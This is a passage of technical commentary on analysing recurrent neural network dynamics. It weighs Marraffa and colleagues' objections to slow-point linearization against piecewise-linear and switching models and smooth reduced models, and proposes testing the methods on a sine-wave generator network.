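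Earlier work described a ring of slow points in the network that remembers an angle. Marraffa and colleagues find one stable and one unstable point on the ring, with two paths leading from the unstable point to the stable one. Near the stable point, states return to the ring about 100 times faster than they move along it, so the memory lasts for a while but eventually drifts to a single angle. They argue that this arrangement survives small changes in the weights, whereas a continuous ring of true fixed points would not.

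All three analyses treat the input as constant within each period of a trial. The theory also covers weak inputs that vary over time, and Marraffa and colleagues apply it to small noise. The three-bit memory is much further from these conditions, because strong pulses arrive at almost every step and move the state a long way.

### Which objections apply to many linear pieces

A single linearization is valid only in a region with simple dynamics, which cannot contain several isolated fixed points, a limit cycle or a chaotic attractor. Marraffa and colleagues correctly point this out, but they wrongly claim that switching and piecewise-linear models, naming the JSLDS as an example of the latter, cannot capture coexisting attractors or chaos either. The clipped memory has two attractors and three linear pieces, and almost-linear networks have reproduced the chaos of the Lorenz and Rössler systems.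 Switching between linear systems is a nonlinear operation, so the limit on each piece does not apply to the whole model.

Their objection to slow points applies to models that omit the drift, as the JSLDS does, whether they use one slow point or many, but it is much weaker for a model that includes the drift. The Hartman–Grobman theorem covers only true fixed points, but Taylor's theorem does not require a fixed point. An expansion around any state is accurate nearby if it keeps the drift, as the twelve moving points on the circle show.

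They also criticize the threshold that separates slow points from the rest as subjective. Using many points makes this worse, since the threshold then determines the number of regimes. Piecewise-linear networks need no threshold. The JSLDS requires choosing a regularizer weight instead of a threshold, and fitted switching models require choosing the number of regimes. The smooth method also requires subjective choices, including the number of reduced variables, the order of the polynomials and the trajectories used for the fit.

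The remaining objection to using many linear pieces is mostly that they are hard to interpret. If a regime has no fixed point, its local eigenvalues may describe motion that the state never completes, so the analyst has to multiply matrices around a loop or trace a boundary through several regions. A smooth reduced model with one or two variables shows its fixed points, loops and basins in a single plot. Switching models work better when a network's behavior changes abruptly, because a low-order polynomial follows sharp corners poorly, and when strong inputs arrive in quick succession, because the smooth reduction assumes that inputs are constant or weak.

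Marraffa and colleagues did not fit a switching model to any of their three networks, so there is no direct comparison of the two approaches' errors. The sine-wave generator would be a good test case. One could fit a recurrent switching model to the same trajectories given to SSMLearn, add regimes until the loop closed, and then compare the frequency, the amplitude and the time a disturbance takes to die out.
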